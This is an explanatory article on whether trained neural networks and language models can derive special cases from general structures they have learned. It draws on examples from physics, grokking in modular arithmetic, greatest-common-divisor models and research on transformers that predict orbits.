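# Whether learned models can derive special cases from a general structure they have learned

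## What deriving a special case from a general law involves

A general law covers many situations. Newton's law of gravity applies to a dropped stone, the Moon and a comet, and anyone who knows it can work out narrower laws for each of them. Each narrower law is a special case of the general one, and working it out is a derivation. A trained model learns regularities from examples, without anyone writing the law into it. It may learn a general structure, meaning a rule, a law or another compact representation that covers many cases. Whether it also gets the special cases right, including those missing from its examples, is a separate question.

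### From gravity to the length of a year

According to Newton, two bodies with masses M and m, a distance r apart, attract each other with a force GMm/r², where G is a constant of nature. Suppose that a planet of mass m circles a star of mass M. Suppose also that the planet is too light to move the star noticeably, and that nothing else pulls on either of them. A body that travels round a circle of radius r at speed v needs an inward force of mv²/r to keep it on the circle. Gravity is the only force available here, so the two expressions must be equal:

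GMm/r² = mv²/r

The planet's mass cancels, which leaves v² = GM/r. In one period T the planet covers the circumference 2πr, so v = 2πr/T. Putting this into the previous equation gives 4π²r²/T² = GM/r, and rearranging gives

T² = 4π²r³/(GM)

For a circular orbit, the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance, which is Kepler's third law. With the Sun's mass and the Earth's distance from it, the formula gives a period of about 365 days.

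WebAssign's *Derivation of Kepler's Laws from Newton's Laws* notes that the circular case needs only algebra, while the full set of Kepler's laws needs calculus. Real orbits are ellipses, for which the University of Texas' *Kepler's third law* derives the same formula with r replaced by a, half the long axis of the ellipse. A circle is the special case in which a equals r.

Besides the law of gravity, the derivation used the force that circular motion requires, the geometry of a circle, and two simplifying assumptions about the masses. A person or a model could know the inverse-square law perfectly and still miss Kepler's third law because they lacked one of these. The derivation also yields the constant 4π²/(GM), which Kepler did not have. This explains why Jupiter's moons follow the same pattern as the planets but with a different constant, because M is then Jupiter's mass instead of the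 Sun's.

### What happens in a limit

Fixing a quantity at some value does not always produce the special case one wants. In special relativity, a body of mass m has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The school formula for slow bodies, ½mv², contains no c. Setting v to zero does not recover this formula, because γ then equals 1 and the energy is zero, which is correct for a body at rest but does not give the energy of a slow one.

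What works is to ask how the expression behaves while v/c shrinks. Eastern Illinois University's *Kinetic Energy at (Very) High Speeds* expands γ as a series:

γ = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

Subtracting 1 from the series for the Lorentz factor and multiplying by mc² gives the kinetic energy, ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …. At low speed, every term after the first is negligible. The second term is ¾(v/c)² times the first, so at a tenth of the speed of light ½mv² should be about 0.75% too low, which agrees with the exact formula.

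| Speed | (γ − 1)mc², in units of mc² | ½mv², in units of mc² | Shortfall of ½mv² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 0.000050004 | 0.00005 | 0.0075% |
| 0.1c | 0.00504 | 0.005 | 0.75% |
| 0.5c | 0.155 | 0.125 | 19% |
| 0.8c | 0.667 | 0.32 | 52% |

At 0.8c the school formula gives less than half the true kinetic energy. At everyday speeds the difference is too small to notice. Bucknell University's *Relativistic Energy* gives the kinetic energy of an 8 kg bowling ball moving at 10 metres per second as 400 joules by the school formula and 400.00000000000033 joules by the relativistic one.

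A limit is the form that a law approaches as some quantity becomes very small or very large. Limits are useful for testing proposed formulas. For example, any formula for kinetic energy that doesn't approach ½mv² at low speed is wrong. Conditions like this, which the true law is known to satisfy and which can be checked without knowing the whole law, are called exact constraints.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* starts from a distinction that Thomas Nickles drew in 1973 between two uses of the word "reduces". Philosophers say an old theory reduces to a new one when the old laws follow from the new ones. Physicists use the word in the opposite direction, saying that relativity reduces to Newton's mechanics as (v/c)² goes to zero. Kinetic energy is a well-behaved example, because the relativistic values smoothly approach the Newtonian ones in this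 limit.

Many limits are less well behaved. The entry gives the example of εx² + x − 9 = 0, which has two solutions for every small positive ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, one solution approaches 9 and the other goes to minus infinity. When ε is exactly zero, only x = 9 remains. Physicists call such a limit singular, and good behaviour close to it is poor evidence about the limit itself. The relation between quantum and classical mechanics is a standard example of a singular limit.

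The entry also reports an objection from the philosopher Lawrence Sklar that only an approximation to Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's mechanics, although textbooks present the law itself as a consequence. Acceleration is constant in Galileo's law, but Newton's gravity weakens with height (by about 0.03% over the first kilometre). Anyone who tests a model against a limit therefore has to decide how close is close enough, and over what range.

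### Four routes down, and one route up

We can derive a special case from a general law by fixing a quantity, as when a constant distance turns the ellipse into a circle, or by taking a limit, as with the kinetic energy. Two other ways matter a great deal for models that work with language.

A reasoner can apply a universal statement to an instance. All birds have feathers and a kiwi is a bird, so a kiwi has feathers. The reasoner has to see that the rule covers the kiwi, but doesn't have to calculate anything. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rules of this kind from single facts. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules sort any poem into haiku and non-haiku, whereas the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth doesn't generalise to other cases.

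One can also combine two stored facts. Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, so the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. Neither fact is strictly a general law, but the inference belongs here because someone can know both facts without ever having combined them. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced this inference inside one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that the model represented Texas internally before it produced Austin.

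With all these routes, if the premises hold and the steps are sound, the conclusion holds too, or for a limit, holds to within an error that one can estimate. Induction, which goes from cases to a law, carries no such guarantee. Kepler found patterns that fitted Tycho Brahe's long record of planetary positions, but nothing in the record ruled out a different pattern for the next planet.

Worse, several laws can fit the same cases. Someone who experimented only with bowling balls couldn't choose between ½mv² and (γ − 1)mc² for kinetic energy, since the two differ by less than one part in a quadrillion at such speeds. Ziming Liu, a physicist who works on machine learning, applies this point to trained models in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, observing that people predict the flight of a ball very well by extending its curve, without solving Newton's equations. Kepler's ellipses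 and Newton's forces likewise predict planetary positions about equally well, but they differ on new problems. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) explains that Newton's formulas also work for cannonballs and tides, which Kepler's laws don't cover.

Training a model is a form of induction, so a wrong answer on a special case can mean either that the model learned the general law but failed to derive the right answer from it, or that it learned a different rule. Orbits have become the standard test. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found no sign of Newton's law in a model that predicted orbits well. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that such a model fits ellipses unless its input is limited to the recent past.

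### How a model learns, and how researchers examine it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple operation to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are called activations, and those of the last layer are the network's output.

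To set a network's weights, a program takes an example from the training data, compares the network's output with the correct one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody types in a law at any step. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models instead work out their own strategies during training, and that as a result their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

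Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network designed for sequences. A transformer splits its input into small units called tokens, which may be pieces of words or, in the orbit experiments, coordinates of planets. It keeps a list of numbers for each token. In every layer, an operation called attention brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and a small network then transforms the result. Developers usually train a transformer to predict the next token.

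The data usually fit more than one rule, so the rule a learner settles on depends largely on its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to favor. Researchers who study this often hope to find a world model, an internal representation of a system's state and how that state changes. For a planet, the state would be masses, positions and velocities.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. If a model that predicts orbits contains the law of gravity, fine-tuning it on a few examples of forces should be enough to teach it to output forces in general.

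To use a linear probe, a researcher freezes the model's weights, records its activations and trains a linear readout (a weighted sum) to recover some quantity from them, such as the distance between planet and star. Success shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model relies on it. Vafa and colleagues add that when a probe can recover several different descriptions of the state from the same activations, it cannot identify which one the model uses.

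Symbolic regression looks for a formula that fits a set of numbers by trying short expressions built from operations such as multiplication, powers and sines, and keeping the ones that fit best. For example, it could return T² ∝ r³ from a table of planetary distances and periods. It can also be used on a trained model's predictions to get a readable guess at the rule behind them.

The simplest check is to test the model on new cases, but what the result shows depends on how much those cases differ from the training data. Developers routinely hold back part of their data for testing. As Mancoridis and colleagues note, a score of 95% on such a sample justifies expecting 95% only on further questions from the same source. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain. For example, a network trained on bodies slower than 0.1c might in effect learn ½mv².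 Its error on held-back slow bodies would never exceed 0.75%, but at 0.8c it would predict only about half the kinetic energy.

### Holding a structure, using it, writing it out

The question of whether a model can derive special cases includes three narrower questions: whether the model has learned the general structure, whether it uses that structure when a special case comes up, and whether it can write out the derivation. For language models, it also matters whether the model gives a single-pass answer, without intermediate steps, or uses written reasoning, also called chain of thought, in which it writes intermediate steps before answering.

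*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that different measures of whether a model has a structure can give very different answers. The researchers assigned unrelated words to the cells of a grid, for instance four by four, and gave language models a long list of words that traced a random walk between neighbouring cells, without mentioning a grid. In four models whose weights are public, the activations gradually took on the grid's layout, with neighbouring words close together, so by that measure the models had the structure.

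The prompt then gave a few examples of a simple rule, such as "move two cells down", and a new word to apply it to. The models were right about 40% of the time on the four-by-four grid, one of their better results. Some models passed 75% when the prompt included every word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule itself cannot explain the whole failure. The researchers call the unused structure "inert".

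They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, commercial models from OpenAI and Google that use written reasoning. These did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When asked to describe the layout, the Gemini models usually mentioned a grid of the right size, although the grading was lenient and ignored where each word was placed. When given the coordinates, they applied the rule almost without error. They still failed when they had to both work out the layout and use it.

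Language models can also state a rule correctly and then break it. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But when the models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then supplied a word that did not rhyme.

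Newer models have narrowed such gaps without removing them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge cases under a rule with how well they list the cases that satisfy it. With written reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Opus scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging on one of the simpler sets of problems. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing, and Opus scored 0.08 lower. Written reasoning closed the gap where the model could carry out the rule step by step.

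A correct written derivation is weaker evidence that a language model can derive a result when the derivation is famous. The steps from Newton's laws to T² = 4π²r³/(GM) appear in many textbooks, so a model may recall them from its training data without working anything out. Changing the problem helps distinguish derivation from recall. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, the same steps would make the period grow as r² instead of r^(3/2).

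## How training can produce a rule instead of a table of cases

A neural network can reproduce its training examples by storing the answers one by one or by computing them from a rule. Only a rule provides answers for examples left out of the training data. Researchers have studied the difference most closely in modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. If the clock has 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, then 100 + 20 gives 7, and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers to add.

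### Why a rule can be cheaper than a table

Suppose someone wants to send all 12,769 answers to a friend. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. A sentence telling the friend to add the numbers and subtract 113 from any result above 112 takes about 500 bits. For ten sums, though, the answers take only 68 bits, fewer than the sentence. The description length of some data is the length of the shortest message that reproduces it. A rule shortens the message if it covers enough cases.

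Real data rarely fit a rule perfectly, so the message must also contain corrections. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) use a standard score for the trade-off between fit and simplicity to compare formulas. The score is n log(mean squared error) + k log n, where n is the number of data points and k is the number of adjustable values in the formula. Lower scores are better. A closer fit reduces the first term, and each extra adjustable value adds to the second.

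The length of the shortest description also depends on which operations it can use. Rocha and colleagues used symbolic regression on 1,200 points and recovered sin(x² + y²) with a residual below 10⁻³². When they removed sine from the permitted operations, the residual of the best formula rose to 0.022.

Weight decay often favours the rule, even though ordinary training doesn't compute a description length and most networks have ample room for a table. It shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it reduces the error enough to offset the shrinking. Storing answers separately takes more weight with every new example, but one rule covers them all, so with enough examples the rule reaches the same accuracy with smaller weights.

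### The delayed jump in test accuracy

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on part of the table for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table and got nearly all of it right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed almost no improvement for 100,000 steps and came close to perfect accuracy only after nearly a million, a delayed jump that the researchers named grokking.

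Networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as many examples as those trained with most of the other changes Power and colleagues tried. Weight decay is not always necessary, since the division run didn't use it. But Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, never saw grokking in their own networks without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. Noise may explain part of the difference. Power and colleagues found that random noise in the updates also helps, while Nanda and colleagues removed one source of noise by computing each update from the entire training set.

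When the networks of Power and colleagues saw 25 to 30% of a table, taking away one more percent lengthened the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50%. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks fitted the training examples but never generalised within the allotted time, even with 95% of the table. That rule is short when written in algebra, but it was evidently hard for this kind of network to find.

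Several later explanations also involve a preference for economical solutions. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the jump to competition between two circuits, or parts of the network, one that memorises and one that generalises. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay to the overall size of the weights, because a network can fit its training data at a size where it still does badly on new data. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, and suggest that it can occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

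### How a transformer adds on a circle

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible sums, and found that it adds numbers by adding angles.

The network first turns each number a into a point on a circle. For a frequency k, the point's coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. Raising a by 1 moves the point by k/113 of a full turn, so after 113 steps it has made exactly k turns and is back where it started, like the hand of a clock.

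The next layers combine the values for a and b using two textbook identities, which amount to adding the angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then scores every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is highest at the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. At k = 14, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widens the gap. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5, and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.6.

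When b is 0, cos(wb) = 1 and sin(wb) = 0, so the identities reduce to cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the score peaks at c = a. The network therefore gets a + 0 = a for every a without storing it, even though a random 30% sample would leave out about 79 of these 113 sums. It derives this special case by fixing b at 0, with no extra step.

The circuit still relies on a small table. It stores ten sine and cosine values for each of the 113 symbols, including 0, rather than calculating them. The table holds 1,130 input values, whereas a table of every answer would hold 12,769. A 114th symbol would have no position on the circles, so the circuit couldn't add it to anything.

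Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses this method by removing frequencies from its output. Removing any of the five made its error much larger, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. This is stronger evidence than a successful linear probe because it shows that the answers depend on the structure.

They also followed the five frequencies through training. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, the circuit grew, but the error on unseen sums hardly changed. That error fell suddenly only in the last stage, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. So a poor test score doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing general.

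Researchers have since found the same trigonometry elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image generator that receives numbers as pictures. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer appears to use one addition circuit whether the input contains numbers or variables that stand for them. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which looks for a common principle behind the different circuits that networks learn, notes that changing the training settings can change which circuit a network learns.

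Large language models can handle clock arithmetic as a special case of ordinary addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, adds hours, days and months. The model first computes an ordinary sum, again using periodic features, and then converts the result to a cycle of 7, 12 or 24.

A network can also learn a rule that only estimates the answer. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a small transformer to tell elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. Elliptic curves are a family of cubic equations, and the rank measures how plentiful a curve's rational solutions are. The network was right more than 99% of the time. The weights of its most informative neuron closely matched a formula that number theorists use to estimate ranks (correlation 0.95), although the training data did not contain the formula.

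### Rules that cover less than their scores suggest

Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two numbers below a million. With numbers written in decimal, the best model was right on 84.7% of random pairs, but in a test of every greatest common divisor from 1 to 100, it could produce only 13 of them.

During training, a model that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers learns a list of divisors, and it answers with the largest one on the list that divides both inputs. In decimal notation, the list consists of products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. A number's last digits show whether any of these divides it, just as a final 0 or 5 shows that it is divisible by 5. For two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 15, the model answers 5, and for 7 and 14 it answers 1 instead of 7.

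The score is high because most pairs have a small greatest common divisor. About 61% of random pairs have no common divisor above 1, and about 84% have one of the 13 greatest common divisors that the model gets right. Testing a special case exposes the model's errors much faster than testing a random sample. It follows from the definition that the greatest common divisor of any number and itself is that number, but by Charton's rules the model would answer 1 for 21 and 21.

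Changing the training data increased the number of divisors the models learned. When Charton included many more small numbers, the decimal model got 48 of the 100 divisors right. Also balancing how often each answer appeared, and writing numbers in bases of 1,000 or more, raised this to between 87 and 91. These models learned new primes roughly in order, as a sieve does, and still answered with the largest divisor they had learned that both numbers shared. None of them used Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of any pair by repeated division.

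*Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to the Collatz sequence, in which an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd number n by 3n + 1. The analysis accounts for 97% of the models' errors on average. Most wrong answers are close to the result of using the correct type of formula with the wrong whole numbers. Such a model has learned part of the structure, and its mistakes are predictable.

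Language models that learn arithmetic from general text can end up with a less unified method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the scores of many answers, but enough of them raise the score of 158 to make it the highest.

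Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons to simple types of this kind. When they switched off one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that type applied to, and by less on other problems. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between an algorithm and a memorised table. Such a mechanism doesn't guarantee that a − 0 = a, because the identity holds only if the neurons that respond add up to the right answer for each value of a.

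This seems to conflict with the two-step method in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, since the two Llama models are closely related. But the descriptions may be partly compatible, because a neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with a period of 2. What looks like a separate heuristic in one analysis could therefore be part of a periodic calculation in the other. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features play a role but argue that they are only part of the mechanism. Their models process several digits as one token, and they caution that models that process digits one at a time might work differently.

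### Straight lines beyond the data

Even near-perfect accuracy on unseen examples is weak evidence of how a model will do on inputs outside the training range. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find a given digit of a number after converting it to another base. The models were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of number and base that were missing from training. But all the numbers were below 1,000 and all the bases were between 2 and 30, and Darade and Thorat point out that the result doesn't prove the method works without limit.

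Training measures error only on the training data, so how a network continues beyond them depends on its inductive bias.

For example, a network can be linear except that its hidden layer replaces negative values with zero. The output of such a network is a chain of straight segments, and each hidden unit can add one bend. If the network is trained on y = x² for x between 0 and 1, and all its bends lie in that range, it continues its last segment beyond x = 1. The slope of x² at 1 is 2, so the network predicts about 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9.

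Adding more segments doesn't fix the prediction at x = 3. If the chain has n equal segments that meet the curve at their ends, its largest error between 0 and 1 is 1/(4n²), which shrinks toward zero as n grows, but its prediction at x = 3 is 5 − 2/n, which always stays below 5.

| Segments | Largest error between 0 and 1 | Prediction at x = 3 (true value 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.016 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 4.8 |
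| 100 | 0.000025 | 4.98 |

Increasing the number of segments from 4 to 100 makes the fit more than 600 times better inside the range, but the prediction at 3 is still almost as wrong as before. Favoring shorter descriptions doesn't solve this either, because a network of this kind can't exactly express the very short rule "multiply x by itself", whatever its weights.

Rocha and colleagues observed the same behaviour in trained networks. They trained a network to fit x² between −3 and 3, using a smoother hidden-layer function that is common in transformers. At x = 200 the network gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A network with an S-shaped function levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Outside the training range, each network's output depended on how it was built, because there were no data there to fit.

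### Whether a model has to be exact

Rocha and colleagues conclude from results like these that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data, and that a close approximation is not enough. They call this criterion "exactness at inference". It applies only to the finished model, so the training that leads to an exact rule may be approximate.

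Extrapolation works for the function |x|, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. A network whose output is made of straight segments can represent this function exactly, and if the training range includes the bend, it extrapolates with almost no error. But being able to represent a function is not enough for a network to extrapolate it. The same network could represent a zigzag with fifty teeth, but training on three of them would not determine where the other forty-seven are.

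A model can also be exact in one respect and approximate in another. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on an inverse-square function of distance from a centre. One group received only the distance, so direction could not affect their answers. These networks had an error of 0.046 in directions missing from training. Their error rose to 4.88 at distances missing from training, because there they had to rely on a fitted curve.

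*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) supports the idea that training can produce an exact rule. Wei's network applies one learned rule at every position of a number, using only neighbouring positions, and settles into discrete states so that small errors cannot build up. After training on 16-digit additions, it added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. Adding one column involves only 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, and 16-digit examples can cover all of them, so a million-digit sum requires no step that was missing from training. Wei built the local rule and the discrete states into the design, and training supplied only the rule's content.

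Evidence from engineering is harder to reconcile with a strict reading of the criterion. *Law-Invariant Operators for Stochastic Mechanics* (Papadopoulos, 2026) describes a network trained to predict how a beam bends when its stiffness varies randomly along its length. The training data used three probability distributions for the stiffness. On two distributions not used in training, the network's average errors were 0.56% and 0.73%, about the same as on the training distributions. When the stiffness also varied more strongly and over longer distances than in training, the errors rose to 1.1% and 1.8%, so the network was only approximate but still useful.

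The range of stiffness patterns in the training data determined how well a network handled other kinds of pattern. For a beam clamped at both ends, Papadopoulos trained one network only on stiffness that varied as a single wave. Its error was 0.3% on patterns of that kind, but 44% and 83% on two other kinds. Another network, trained on stiffness values chosen independently at random along the beam, had an error below 1.3% on all four kinds of pattern tested.

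Papadopoulos also found a case where an exact structure clearly helped. In a simpler problem, a small network had an average error of 0.6% under changed conditions, but its worst error was 46%. A linear formula with exactly the right structure had essentially no error on any of 5,000 test cases. But Papadopoulos had supplied the one nonlinear part as an input, so neither model had to learn it.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as generalising. If it means matching the true process at any distance from the data, an approximation fails almost by definition, and the beam results don't contradict this. But that criterion is too strict if generalising means staying accurate enough to be useful. The formula ½mv² is inexact, yet it works for bodies of any mass as long as they move slowly compared with light. The beam networks were similarly reliable where the new stiffness patterns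 resembled those in training, even though the patterns' probabilities had changed.

A model can get a special case right without any general rule if its training data surround that case. Limiting cases are harder to get right this way, because training data often stop well short of the extremes involved.

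## Whether models that predict orbits hold the law of gravity

A network that predicts where a planet will be next might compute the force on it, continue an ellipse, or combine shortcuts that happen to work. Physicists know both the general law and the narrower laws that follow from it, so researchers can search a trained model for each. Since 2025, several groups have studied very similar models and reached conflicting conclusions.

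### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They left out the planets' weak pull on each other, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse. They turned each system into a sequence of about 1,000 positions of the planets and their star, at intervals of either a week or six months. The sequences contained no masses or velocities.

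To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins. The axes ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun, so each bin was about 0.014 AU wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. But planets usually move little between observations, so repeating the last position would score about 0.998. The size of the errors is therefore a better guide. The transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

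### How the inductive bias probe works

Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that has learned the state of a system should easily learn new things that depend on that state. In their test, the inductive bias probe, they fine-tuned copies of the model on many small, artificial datasets and examined each copy's outputs on other inputs.

The simplest version uses a walk along a row of five squares, starting at square 1. The walks "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on square 2. The researchers toss a coin to label each square 0 or 1, fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 walks labelled by their final square, and let it label other walks. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. A model that tracks the current square should always give the two walks the same label, and often give different labels to walks that end on different squares.

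Let φ(x) be the true state after input x, and m_D(x) the model's answer after fine-tuning on dataset D. Let 1(y, y′) equal 1 if two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. With E for the average over datasets and pairs of inputs, the scores for respecting and distinguishing states are

R-IB = E[1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

A model that always outputs 0 respects states perfectly but doesn't distinguish them, so both scores matter. Both are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get. On the five squares, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, even though the moves it ranked highest were always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

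A planet's state varies continuously, so for orbits the probe measures how far apart two answers are:

I(x, x′) = −E[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²]

The researchers calculate the same quantity, I\*, for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true positions, velocities and masses. They then group pairs of inputs by their value of I\* and average the model's I within each group. If the model generalised from the state as the oracle does, each group's average would match its I\*.

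Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit transformer on 100 datasets whose outputs were weighted sums of the state. The model often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones.

### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the transformer to output the force vector on each planet of our solar system, and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the strongest one on each orbit had length 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The force then points from the planet to the Sun, and its length is (r_min/r)², where r_min is the planet's smallest distance from the Sun. The transformer still predicted the forces poorly, while an oracle that predicted each force from only the two labelled points with the most similar true states did well.

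In a larger test, they fine-tuned the transformer on the size of the force in thousands of systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. Another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), which alternates between positive and negative as the distance r grows. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

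Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and each sample was a different selection of 1,000 of them. The five formulas are therefore unstable fits to one complicated function. They are good evidence that this function isn't Newton's law, but only weak evidence that the network switches between laws.

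The larger test also required information that the orbits barely contain. A planet's mass cancels out of its motion, as it did in the derivation of Kepler's third law, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. Because the planets' masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000, the researchers included two labelled forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The network still had to store a separate constant for each system in its weights, whereas the oracle received the masses.

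This can't explain the whole failure. The transformer also got the scaled forces in our solar system wrong, and those did not depend on the masses. The researchers also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose mass ratio can be inferred from their motion. Symbolic regression then gave m₁/eʳ, which at least shrinks with distance but is still wrong.

An appendix reports a test of three language models that were among the best in mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin. It gave the size of the force at ten of them, without saying what the numbers measured, and asked for the values at the other 440.

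Someone who suspected an inverse-square law could solve this by multiplying a given value by r² to get a constant, then dividing that constant by r² at the last position. In the published example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the given value is 0.00002908. There r² is about 728.3, so the constant is 0.0212. A second given value yields the same constant to within 0.05%. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is about 656.5, so the answer should be 0.0212/656.5, or about 0.0000323. The two given values are for almost the same distance, so they would fit other powers of r as well, but ten values spread along an elongated orbit would narrow the choice of power.

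Most of the language models' predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on those predictions did not recover Newton's law. The law appears in many texts of the kind these models train on, so they are more likely to have failed to apply it when the prompt did not mention force than to have never learned it. The test covered only five solar systems.

### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues found a partial answer to what these models have learned, if not the true state, by studying Othello, a board game in which players place pieces on an 8 × 8 board and flip their opponent's. They trained several types of network on 20 million games, written only as lists of moves. The transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time.

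When the researchers fine-tuned one of the networks to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. The inductive bias probe showed the same tendency. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.63 when the boards allowed different moves and 0.46 when they allowed the same ones. All five types of network showed such a gap.

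This makes sense because training a network to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish between two boards that allow the same moves, at least until the legal moves differ later in the game.

But the networks learned something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict which colour had more pieces. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that earlier training. Networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on such tasks.

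### Ellipses or forces

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure on orbits partly to the bins. Each bin is a separate token that starts out as an arbitrary symbol, like the numbers in the grokking experiments, so the network has to learn from the orbits that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours.

The researchers examined the trained model that Vafa and colleagues had released. They tried to predict each bin's position with a linear function of its list of numbers, but the R² was only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. It is hard to compute 1/r² accurately from such imprecise positions.

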